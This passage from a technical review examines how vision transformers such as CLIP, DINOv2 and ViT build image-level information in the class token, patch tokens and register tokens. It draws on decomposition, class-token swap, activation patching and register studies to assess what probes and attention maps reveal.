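We can illustrate the split with the worked example from the first section, defining the score as the class token's first entry minus its second, with no final LayerNorm.

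| Source | Vector added | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | 1.000 |
| Class token, through attention | (0, 0.151) | −0.151 |
| Patch A | (0.623, 1.869) | −1.246 |
| Patch B | (0.302, 0.151) | 0.151 |
| Patch C | (0.150, 0) | 0.150 |
| MLP | (0.849, −0.425) | 1.274 |
| Total | (2.924, 1.746) | 1.178 |

Patch A received 62% of the attention but lowered the class score more than any other source. Attention rollout would rank it as the most important patch without showing that it lowered the score, because rollout's shares are never negative.

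Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP's image representation in this way and found that the last few attention layers supply most of the direct contribution. They also measured only a small loss after averaging the MLPs' contributions. Together, these results suggest that most of the image-specific content in CLIP's output enters the class token through late attention.

### What each patch adds in CLIP's last layers

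Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, used the attention terms to study what individual patches add to the class token. They sum a patch's terms over the heads of one layer and map the result into the space that CLIP shares with text. In the notation above, the contribution of patch $i$ is

$$C_i^\ell = \sum_h a_i^{\ell,h}\, v_i^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h}\, P$$

where $P$ is CLIP's final projection. Because $C_i^\ell$ is in the same space as text, they can compare it directly with the embedding of a word such as "dog".

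Two tests used COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with a box drawn around each object. Region accuracy is how often the category closest to the average contribution of the patches inside a box is the right one. Pointing accuracy is how often the patch that best matches an object's category is inside that object's box. The same tests were run on the final patch tokens.

| Source of the patch vectors | ViT-B/16 region | ViT-B/16 pointing | ViT-L/14 region | ViT-L/14 pointing |
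|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3% | 19.9% | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| Contributions, fourth-last layer | 7.9% | 38.4% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
| Contributions, third-last layer | 25.5% | 60.9% | 32.9% | 60.9% |
| Contributions, second-last layer | 37.0% | 62.7% | 42.8% | 64.9% |
| Contributions, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% | 47.1% | 68.9% |

In CLIP's last layer, the class token still receives information tied to particular image regions, and by then that information is about objects. This differs from the three-stage account, which places local content in the early layers.

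The attention weights matter to this result. When Liu and colleagues tested the last layer's values without the weights, region accuracy in ViT-B/16 was only 8.4%. Each head has its own weights, so the weights affect both the size of a patch's contribution and the mix of head outputs in it.

The final patch tokens did badly partly because of the skip connection. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the attention updates to the patch tokens had a region accuracy of 35.7%. The skip connection then added the patches' old states, which reduced the accuracy to 15.1%.

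These contributions match objects well even though, as Li and colleagues found, the class token's attention in CLIP's late layers falls mostly on a few background patches. Both can be true because region accuracy uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length and so doesn't measure how much a contribution changes the class token. A patch on a dog can match "dog" closely even if it adds much less to the class token than a background patch that matches no category.

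The pointing results show that object information often stays near the object, even after the patches have exchanged information in many layers. However, in about a third of cases the best match was outside the box.

### Which layers account for the last MLP

Chatzoudis and colleagues traced the output of CLIP's last MLP back to features from earlier layers. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it predicts the output of an MLP. It uses sparse features from that layer and all earlier ones:

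$$\hat y_L = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f_i\, W^{i \to L}, \qquad \text{share}_i = \frac{\langle f_i W^{i \to L},\; \hat y_L \rangle}{\lVert \hat y_L \rVert^2}$$

Here $f_i$ lists the feature activations of the token just before the MLP in layer $i$, and $W^{i \to L}$ is a learned matrix. The shares add up to 1, and a layer's share is negative when its contribution opposes the total.

For patch tokens, most of each MLP's predicted output came from features in the same layer. In ViT-B/16, the class token's predicted output came from features in many layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much as the last layer.

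Predictions for a single image relied on fewer layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues ranked the 12 layers separately for each image, then replaced the last MLP's update to the class token with a prediction that used only some of the layers. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Original model | All 12 layers | Without the top layer | Only the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
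| COCO | 43.1% | 43.3% | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.5% | 74.9% | 80.5% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, removing the top layer lowered performance by 5.7 points, while keeping only the top four layers barely lowered it. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that a few layers dominate the final representation.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test covers one MLP and leaves out everything that attention adds. Gandelsman and colleagues' test suggests that CLIP's MLPs add little image-specific content directly, so there may have been little to lose. Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't test a version with all 12 layers removed, which would have shown how much there was to lose.

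Early layers may also have large shares because they supply a component that is the same for every image. The transcoder has no constant term, so its features must supply any constant part of the output. Suppose the output is (10, 1), where the 10 is the same for all images and the 1 is specific to this image. If features from the first layer supply (10, 0) and features from the last supply (0, 1), their shares are 100/101 = 0.99 and 0.01, even though everything specific to the image comes from the last layer. The early class token could easily supply the constant part, because few layers have updated its fixed starting vector.

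A share measures how useful a layer's features are for predicting the output. The real MLP receives only the state in its own layer, so a high share for layer 2 doesn't mean that layer 2 wrote part of the last update.

### Direct and indirect effects

Splitting the final class token into layer contributions counts only what each layer adds directly to the token. An early layer can contribute very little directly and still be essential, because later layers use its output.

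The split has no separate terms for updates to the patch tokens. These updates affect the class token only by changing the values it later collects from the patches and the attention weights it gives them. If layer 2 detects edges and layer 11 passes a "wheel" feature built from those edges to the class token, the split attributes the feature to layer 11 alone.

Chatzoudis and colleagues provide evidence of how much these indirect effects matter. They replaced ViT-B/32's MLP updates with transcoder predictions, for either the class token or the patches, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100. The unmodified model's accuracy was 61.7%.

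| Layers replaced, counted from 0 | Class token only | Patch tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| 7 to 11 | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| 3 to 11 | 61.7% | 54.2% |
| 0 to 11 | 61.7% | 51.1% |

The MLP updates to the patch tokens do not directly contribute to the final class token, but small errors in them lowered accuracy by more than 10 points when the replacement included the early layers. Part of this drop comes from errors accumulating over more layers. Some changes also do not show up in accuracy. Replacing all the class token's MLP updates left accuracy almost the same but changed 10.4% of the predictions.

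The residual replacement model estimates indirect effects for individual features. The strength of the link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the class relative to the average class, and $u'$ is the earlier feature's median activation over the dataset. For example, let a "green" feature have an activation of 2 and a median of 0. If each unit of it raises a later "Granny Smith" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the class score by 3, the link has a strength of 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The "green" vector could be at right angles to the direction that the classifier uses, so its direct contribution would be zero.

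The formula uses gradients, so it treats effects as proportional to a feature's activation, which is only approximately true. Still, averaged over circuits of different sizes, the selected features preserved 94% of the supervised ViT's class score, measured from a baseline with every feature at its median. Randomly chosen features preserved 30%.

The distinction between direct and indirect effects also helps explain why the final classifier does worse than trained probes at middle depth. The class token's state after layer 6 remains part of the final sum, so applying the final classifier to it measures the direct contribution of the starting vector and the first six layers, apart from the effect of LayerNorm. Class information in that state that only a trained probe can detect will change the prediction only if a later layer uses it.

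## Whether later layers use what the class token holds

Probe accuracy on the class token rises with depth, which suggests that the model builds up its representation of the image in this token. A probe measures only what information is present, so to find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the class token partway through the network and measure how the prediction changes.

### The argument for gradual building

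The argument that the representation builds up in the class token has three premises:

1. Image-level information becomes decodable from the token step by step.
2. The token keeps this information from layer to layer.
3. The prediction depends on the information that the token gained in earlier layers.

There is good evidence that the information becomes decodable gradually. Probe accuracy rose at every layer of Krishna Kumar's ViT-B/16, and *Lab Note* reports a gradual rise in five models.

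However, probe accuracy could rise even if the class token kept nothing from earlier layers. Suppose each layer replaced the token's state with a new summary of the patches. Patch tokens contain more class information in deeper layers, so each summary would contain more than the last, and probe accuracy would rise just as steadily.

The skip connection adds the class token's old state to each layer's update, so later layers don't replace it entirely, but their updates can still cancel or outweigh the information in it. The old state also has indirect effects. It helps determine which patches the class token attends to in later layers, and the patch tokens can take in information from it. Replacing the old state with another vector tests all these effects at once.

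### Does the class token keep its label information?

The most direct evidence comes from informal experiments that a blogger known only as lrast posted in January and February 2026. The blogger published the code as *Investigations into the information content and causal impact of CLS tokens*, but some of the results there lack a working script to reproduce them.

In the February experiment, lrast ran a ViT-B/16 on small images from 200 classes. At one layer, lrast shuffled the class tokens among the images in a batch, so that most images continued with another image's class token but kept their own patch tokens. lrast then tested the class token at every layer with linear probes trained on normal class tokens. The probes in later layers would often give the other image's label if the token kept its old label information, but would soon give the correct label again if the token gathered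 that information afresh.

Accuracy fell almost to chance at the layer where the swap took place, then recovered at a rate that depended on depth. Probes in the earliest and latest layers were relatively unaffected by swaps in preceding layers, even the layer just before, while probes in the middle layers were more sensitive, including to swaps several layers back.

The class token therefore seems to accumulate some label information at middle depth. Near the output, a single layer can add enough new information to outweigh a token from the wrong image. This is consistent with the large updates that Raghu and colleagues measured in the late layers of ViT-B/16. The quick recovery in the earliest layers tells us less, because the class token contains little label information there.

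A swap removes the right information and also adds wrong information, which the skip connection carries forward. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a dog by a score that is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". The score is the sum of what the old class token contributes and what later layers add. For simplicity, assume that later layers add the same amount whatever happens to the old token.

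| Old token | Later updates | Normal score | Old token replaced by an average one | Old token swapped for a cat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

When the old token contributes 3, the swap changes the prediction to "cat", even though the later updates alone are enough to give "dog". When it contributes 1, the prediction is still "dog" after the swap, even though the old token supplied a fifth of the normal score. Low accuracy after a swap therefore doesn't prove that the correct label is missing, nor does high accuracy prove that the old token contributed nothing.

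### Leaving the class token out until the last layer

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) removed the class token from the first 11 of the 12 layers in a trained ViT-B/16, so the patches attended only to one another in those layers. For layer 12, they inserted a class token that had gone through the earlier layers without the patches. This token was the same for every image, so all of its information about the image had to come from the last layer.

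They also applied the model's unchanged classifier to single patch tokens after the last layer of the normal model. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet.

| Token that the classifier receives | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, normal model | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token, inserted at layer 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| One patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
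| One patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

A single layer brought the class token to 93% of the model's normal accuracy without retraining. Most correct predictions therefore don't require the class token to have gathered information in earlier layers.

Ghiasi and colleagues' experiment shows how much the last layer can supply to a class token that has no information about the image. It does not show what the token normally contains when it reaches that layer, so it does not fully support their conclusion that the token captures global information mostly at the last layer rather than building it up throughout the network. In Krishna Kumar's ViT-B/16, probe accuracy on the class token had almost reached its final level by layer 11.

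The loss of 5.6 points isn't negligible either, because it raises the error rate from 15.8% to 21.4%, an increase of about a third. We can't attribute all of the extra mistakes to the missing information, because the experiment made two other changes. The patches lost access to the class token for 11 layers, which may have altered them. The inserted token was also unlike a normal one, because it had no patches to attend to and attended only to itself at every layer. An average of real class tokens from layer 11 would have been a closer substitute.

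During training, the model had also never received a class token at such a late layer. CaiT and other models designed to add the class token late are trained that way from the start.

### Swapping class tokens in five models

In the January experiment, lrast shuffled the class tokens within batches of 128 ImageNet images and measured the final accuracy of ViT-B/16, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. An image received another image's token more than 99% of the time. In all five models, shuffling had little effect on accuracy until the last layers, although probes could extract label information much earlier. *Lab Note* concludes that the network never uses the information in early class tokens.

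But some of these models also use other tokens to make predictions. The version of DeiT in this test averages predictions from the class token and a second token trained to match another network's predictions. The DINOv2 classifier receives the average of the patch tokens as well as the class token. After a swap, these other tokens still come from the correct image, which could hide damage to the class token.

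As a control, lrast switched the other inputs off. In DeiT, this lowered accuracy further only for swaps in the later layers, while in DINOv2 the further drop was roughly the same wherever the swap was made. With only the class token as input, accuracy fell to chance for a swap at the last layer, as expected.

The classifier in the CLIP test averaged the final patch tokens and ignored the class token, so swapping the class token at the last layer couldn't have changed the prediction. The result therefore isn't evidence about how CLIP uses its class token. According to *Lab Note*, CLIP doesn't use class tokens for its readout, but that is true only of this added classifier. CLIP forms its image embedding from the final class token. Even in this test, a probe on that token was more accurate than the averaging classifier.

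Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all the class token's MLP updates in CLIP, and accuracy barely fell when measured with CLIP's own readout. But the replacements reproduced about 90% of the variance in MLP outputs, averaged over tokens and layers, so they probably preserved most of the information. The result therefore doesn't show whether later layers need that information.

### Patching a model that counts

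*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes and interventions in a model that counts objects. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer ViT-B/32 on synthetic images containing one to ten black shapes. Each shape filled either one patch or three patches in a row, so no patch was partly covered. There were 100 images for each count, and the model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

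Their method, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The researchers run the model on a source image and a target image, then replace token $i$ after layer $\ell$ of the target run:

$$z_{\ell,\,\text{target}}^i \leftarrow z_{\ell,\,\text{source}}^i$$

To test whether later layers use the class token's state, researchers can copy that state at one layer from a run on a source image into a run on a target image, then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the prediction moves towards the one for the source image, the later layers causally use the copied state.

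In the main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. The model correctly predicts 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang ran each of six experiments on this pair at every layer and measured the difference between the model's scores for "2" and "1".

| Copied state | Source | Target | Where the prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|
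| Rectangle's patches | Two objects | One object | Early layers, from 1 to 2 |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | One object | Two objects | Early layers, from 2 to 1 |
| Square's patch | Two objects | One object | Middle layers, from 1 to 2 |
| Square's patch | One object | Two objects | Middle layers, from 2 to 1 |
| Class token | Two objects | One object | Final layers, from 1 to 2 |
| Class token | One object | Two objects | Final layers, from 2 to 1 |

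The early flips are easy to explain, since copying the rectangle's patches amounts to adding the rectangle to the image. The results for the square are more surprising because the square is in both images. Copying its patch shouldn't change the count if the patch represents only the square, so by middle depth the patch must also contain information about the rest of the image.

The class token shows the clearest gap between what a probe can detect and what the model uses. In the middle layers, a linear probe extracted the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, but copying the token at those layers didn't change the prediction. Copying the square's patch at middle depth did change the prediction, even though probes recovered the count much less accurately from object patches.

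Some of this pattern follows from the architecture. Before the first layer, the class token is the same in both runs, so copying it has no effect. After the last layer, it is the classifier's only input, so copying it must transfer the prediction, and copying a patch can't change the prediction. The architecture doesn't determine where between these two points the prediction starts to depend more on the class token than on the patches. The experiments show that this happens late in this model.

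Another image pair suggests that the class token stops depending on the patches around layer 9 (of 12, numbered from 0). The source image had a rectangle and three squares, and the target had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's state from source to target raised the predicted count from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8, but had no effect from layer 9 on. Copying one square as well raised the count to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but only to 2 at layer 8. Copying two squares along with the rectangle never raised it to 4, the number of shapes in the source image.

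Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding count information from the patches to the class token in the middle layers, which would override a copied token. By the final layers, the class token holds a stable answer. They call this explanation preliminary.

The same general pattern appeared in 20 image pairs, but the tests covered only one model and one simple task. Counting may also depend more than classification does on information the class token collects in later layers, because a correct count has to include every object, while one distinctive patch can be enough to recognise a dog.

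### Redundancy and repair

In these experiments, the model often reaches the right answer without the earlier class token's information, but it may still use that information in a normal run. If the earlier class token and the later updates both contribute to the correct class, and either is sufficient by itself, removing one would leave accuracy unchanged even though the model normally uses both.

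This kind of redundancy also occurs outside the class token. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work showing that networks with skip connections usually lose little accuracy when one block is removed. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that removing attention steps from vision transformers does more damage than removing the same number of MLP steps. This may be because attention repeatedly brings in information that the MLPs alone can't supply.

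Later layers may also change their output when an earlier layer is damaged, an effect known as self-repair. The main evidence comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer's output is removed, later layers partly compensate. At layer 23, where the relationship was closest, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes that followed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in many later layers of several models, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

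*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that removing a component can underestimate its contribution when a later component normally works against it. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to a score, and a later MLP responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the score falls by only 2, though the head contributed 3.

There is also some evidence of self-repair in vision models. In a study of MambaVision, a hybrid vision model, researchers removed blocks singly and in groups and compared the effects with those of random disturbances of the same size. How much the rest of the network compensated depended on both the size of the disturbance and what the missing blocks had computed. But the researchers removed whole blocks, so their results don't show that later layers repair a damaged class token.

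The class token could recover without self-repair, because later layers would collect the label from the same patches whether or not the token was damaged. Comparing the later layers' updates to the token in a normal run and a swapped run would help distinguish these explanations. If the updates stay the same, the patches are supplying the label again. If they change to offset the swap, the model is repairing the damage. Neither lrast nor Huang and Chang report this comparison.

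Jacobs and colleagues describe DINOv2's paths as self-correcting because they bend back after a small disturbance, but this could happen even if later layers didn't respond to the disturbance. Suppose a state has length 10 and noise of length 1 pushes it sideways, turning it by 5.7 degrees. If later layers then add 10 in the original direction, as they would have without the noise, the angle shrinks to 2.9 degrees.

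### Combinations that never occur naturally

Interventions can also mislead by putting the model into a state that no real image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In tests on real networks, three common kinds of intervention also produced states unlike the natural ones.

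A class-token swap has the same problem on a larger scale. The new class token and the patch tokens are each normal states, but a class token from a picture of a dog does not normally occur with patches from a picture of a bus. Huang and Chang's image pairs reduce this problem because the images in each pair differ only in which shapes are present.

Grant and colleagues consider such a mismatch harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. It is a problem when it activates pathways that the model doesn't use for real images, because the prediction may then change, or stay the same, for the wrong reason.

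This concern is more serious when an intervention changes the prediction. For example, the square's patch might change the count only because its state doesn't fit the other image. It is less likely that class-token swaps in five models all happened to activate alternative pathways that preserved the right answer, although the experiments can't rule this out.

### Where the class information builds up

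If later layers can replace what the class token had gathered, the same information must be available elsewhere, most likely in the patch tokens. Vilas and colleagues cut attention in ViT-B/32 to test how patch tokens acquire class information. Normally, the model's classifier ranks the correct class first for 60.73% of patch tokens after the last layer. When they stopped the patches from attending to one another, this figure fell to 0.12%, close to the chance level of 0.1%. When they instead cut the attention between the patches and the class token, the figure didn't change.

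In this model, patches build up class information by exchanging it with one another, without needing the class token. Ghiasi and colleagues' single-patch tests also show that this information is widely available by the last layer. The researchers interpret that layer as a learned form of average pooling that leaves every token with roughly the same information. But they tested only for class information, so the patches may still differ in other ways.

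In another February experiment, lrast measured how much label information a single layer can collect from the patches, using the last four of DINOv2-Base's 12 layers. The model ran normally up to the chosen layer, where a substitute token replaced the class token. After that one layer, a small network predicted the label from the substitute. lrast trained this network and the distribution that supplied the substitutes, but left DINOv2 unchanged.

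The substitutes gave much higher accuracy than the real class token in the first two of these four layers, but the class token was as good or better in the last two. So a few layers before the end, the patches contain label information that the class token either doesn't have yet or holds in a form that is harder to read.

The comparison favours the substitutes, because lrast trained them specifically for predicting ImageNet labels. DINOv2's class token had a different training objective, and before the last layer it may also have to hold information that later layers use. The results are also preliminary. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and the choice of starting weights made the real class token do worse at the last layer, so its advantage there may be larger than measured.

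Accuracy was almost the same whether a substitute replaced the real class token or was added next to it, and slightly higher with replacement. When both were present, the substitute could have drawn extra label information from the class token, but it apparently gained nothing from it. This suggests that the patches also contain the class token's label information.

These findings are stronger evidence that label information builds up gradually in the network as a whole than that it does so in the class token. The class token accumulates some label information in the middle layers, but the last layers can get most of it again from the patches.

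Even where later layers could recover the label without the class token's intermediate states, those states can still affect some patch tokens. When Ma and colleagues blocked patches from attending to the class token in the 24-layer DINOv2, the average norm of the high-norm patch tokens fell by 76%.

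## Image-level information outside the class token

By the last layers, patch tokens also contain information about the whole image. In the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting model, a probe on a single object patch recovered the number of objects in the image with more than 90% accuracy, although copying that patch no longer changed the model's prediction.

In large models, image-level information also collects in a few patch tokens that have lost much of the information about their own patch. These tokens complicate the usual view that the class token summarizes local patches, as do the extra tokens that researchers introduced to replace them.

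### High-norm patch tokens

LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, worked well with features from the original DINO but poorly with those from DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did well at estimating depth and labelling regions. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced the problem to a small number of patch tokens with very high norms. In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150.

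These tokens began to differ from the others around layer 15, and they appeared only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. Size isn't the only factor, since base-sized versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a supervised model) also had them, while the original DINO didn't. The affected patches looked much like their neighbours, as patches of plain background do.

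Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to compare their contents.

| Property | Class token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy | Not tested | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels, error | Not tested | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car, accuracy | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |
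| ImageNet class, accuracy | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

High-norm tokens contain less local information than ordinary patch tokens and more information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse their tokens to store and process image-level information.

### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which the readout ignores, so that the model could store any information it needed to outside the patch tokens. They retrained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three.

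Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the share of images in which LOST located an object correctly from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset, and raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. OpenCLIP's LOST result fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. A single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but most experiments used four.

The registers replaced the high-norm patches as the place where the model kept image-level information outside the class token. In a model without registers, a probe on a high-norm patch identified the type of aircraft with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, a probe on that register reached 71.1%. Accuracy on ordinary patch tokens hardly changed, at 15.5% without registers and 14.5% with one.

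### What the model needs from these tokens

The aircraft probes show what the tokens contain, but not whether the model uses it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues tested this by intervening on the neurons that create the high norms, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). In the 12-layer OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6 (numbering layers from 0) were consistently very active on the high-norm patches. In the 24-layer DINOv2, fewer than 25 neurons at layer 17 were.

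For each of these neurons, they copied the highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else, which moved the high norm to that patch. They could also move the high norm to a blank token added outside the image, and that token then worked much like a trained register.

Setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each attention head an extra key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images, then brought accuracy back to 71.3%. The added vectors contained nothing about the image being classified. OpenCLIP therefore needs something like a high-norm token to attend to, but its accuracy in this test didn't depend on image-specific information in that token.

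A model may need such a token because softmax forces every head to give away all its attention, even when the head has nothing useful to add. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, study tokens that draw a large share of attention from many others, called attention sinks. They describe two ways a head can use one:

- **Doing nothing.** The sink's value is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a zero value and the rest to values of length 10, its output has a length of at most 0.5.
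- **Broadcasting.** The sink's value has a normal length, so every token that attends to it receives much the same vector.

The 40-layer DINOv2 had both kinds of sink. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length. Replacing a broadcast value with one from another image changed the final patch tokens much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. The broadcast was therefore largely the same for every image in the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested.

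They also found that in two DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model, the main sink is the class token in early layers and patch tokens in deeper ones.

### When the class token stops being an average of patches

Many uses of attention maps assume that the final class token is an average of local patch features, weighted by the last layer's attention. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. Under this assumption, a patch with a weight of 0.1 would supply a tenth of the image representation.

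High-norm patch tokens violate this assumption because they contain little local information. A large weight on one of them doesn't mean that the model relied on that part of the image. Registers add a second problem, since the last layer's attention output then has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

Lappe and Giese measured how the class token's last-layer attention was divided between patches and registers in four DINOv2 models with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the small and base models, most of the attention went to patches, while in the large and giant models, more went to the registers. The division varied greatly between images in the giant model, and for some images almost none went to the patches.

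To find out how much each part mattered, they restricted the last attention layer. In one run the class token could draw only on patches, and in another only on registers. They compared each result with the normal output using centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

$X$ and $Y$ have one row per image, with the average row subtracted. $XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between all pairs of images, and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations arrange the images in the same way, even if one is rotated or enlarged, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

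Suppose the normal output represents a bright animal as (1, 1), a dark animal as (1, −1), a bright vehicle as (−1, 1) and a dark vehicle as (−1, −1). If the patches supply only the first entry, the restricted output separates animals from vehicles but not bright from dark. The numerator of CKA is 16 and the two traces in the denominator are 32 and 16, so CKA is 16/√(32 × 16) ≈ 0.71.

In the small and base models, the patch-only output had a CKA close to 1 with the normal output, so the assumption holds well there. The two outputs lost this alignment as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the normal output than the patch-only output was.

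Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the normal output, with one image for each of 1,000 classes, and tested it on the restricted outputs. It did poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models. They conclude that these models don't extract class information from the patches in the last layer. But the classifier was fitted to the normal output, so it could also have failed because the patch part holds class information in a different form. Training a classifier on the patch-only output would distinguish between these explanations.

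For one image, the patch part of the giant model's output was almost exactly at right angles to the whole attention output (cosine similarity −0.0092). Lappe and Giese acknowledge that this is an extreme case. A large register contribution common to all images could also lower the cosine without affecting how the model distinguishes images. CKA is better evidence because it subtracts the average first.

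For the same reason, the giant model's registers must carry image-specific information. If they supplied the same vector for every image, subtracting the average would leave nothing to align. The state of the highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but this is due to a few very large dimensions. LayerNorm shrinks those dimensions before attention, so smaller differences can still matter.

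This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' result with fixed keys and values, which came from a much smaller OpenCLIP model. Fesser and colleagues also found largely constant broadcasts in a giant DINOv2, but they measured the effects on patch tokens, while Lappe and Giese measured the class token's output.

### The class token as its own register

Registers aren't necessary for this kind of failure. The class token passes through every layer and can store image-level information, and its skip connection carries that information past the last attention step. Lappe and Giese therefore argue that the class token is itself a register. With the skip connection included, its state after attention in a model without registers is

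$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_0 v_0 + z_{\text{previous}}$$

where $a_0 v_0$ comes from the class token's attention to itself and $z_{\text{previous}}$ is its old state. A low $a_0$ therefore doesn't mean that the token relies little on its earlier contents. The balance also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which no attention map includes.

Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch part and the old state in DINOv2 models without registers. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the old state dominated in the giant one. The smaller models' class tokens also changed abruptly in the last layer, while the giant model's was already close to its final direction one layer earlier. Jacobs and colleagues found a sharp late turn in a giant DINOv2 with registers, which is compatible with Lappe and Giese's result if most of the turn happens before the last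 layer.

A long vector may still contain little image-specific information, so they repeated the CKA test with only the patch part or only the old state. In the larger models, the patch part again did not match the normal output.

The old state is made of information that the class token collected from patches in earlier layers, so the giant model does use the patches. The last layer's attention is therefore a poor guide to where the image representation came from.

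### What this means for attention maps

Registers make attention maps cleaner, but not necessarily better as explanations. A map shows how the class token divides its attention among the patches, but in a large model those patches may have little influence on the result.

Researchers often scale each of these maps to its own minimum and maximum, as Ma and colleagues do, which can hide how much attention the patches receive in total. If the class token gave the patches 90% of its attention for one image and 5% for another, with the same relative weights across patches, the two scaled maps would look identical.

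Lappe and Giese found no such gap between the patches and the output in the small and base DINOv2 models. For the larger models, a map should at least come with the share of attention that goes to registers and a comparison between the patch-only output and the normal output. Lappe and Giese go further and recommend that future models have neither registers nor a class token in the hidden layers.

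### From the class token to the patches and back

Darcet and colleagues showed that high-norm patches contain image-level information, but not how it gets there. Ma and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the class token. Working with the 24-layer DINOv2 without registers, they used object outlines to divide each photograph's patches into three groups. Foreground patches contained part of an object. "Rogue" patches contained only background but received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any foreground patch in the same image. The remaining patches were ordinary background.

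In the attention maps discussed earlier, these background patches begin attending strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15, and the class token concentrates its attention on them from about layer 18. The patches' norms rise sharply in between, around layer 17, where Jiang and colleagues also found the high-norm neurons.

The order alone doesn't establish a cause, so Ma and colleagues limited how much attention a patch could give to the class token. If patch $i$ gives the class token $A_{i0}$ and the limit is $\Omega$, the new weights are

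$$\tilde A_{i0} = \min(A_{i0}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1 - \tilde A_{i0}}{1 - A_{i0}} \quad (j \neq 0)$$

The second formula redistributes the freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to their original attention weights. The limit applied at every layer and didn't directly alter the class token's own attention to the patches.

| Limit | Norm of rogue patches | Norm of foreground patches | Class token's attention to rogue patches | Class token's attention to foreground patches |
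|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 522.96 | 56.65 | 0.286 | 0.415 |
| 0.3 | 354.27 | 55.30 | 0.247 | 0.410 |
| 0.2 | 288.84 | 54.51 | 0.216 | 0.419 |
| 0.1 | 173.09 | 52.84 | 0.139 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 124.13 | 51.27 | 0.115 | 0.450 |

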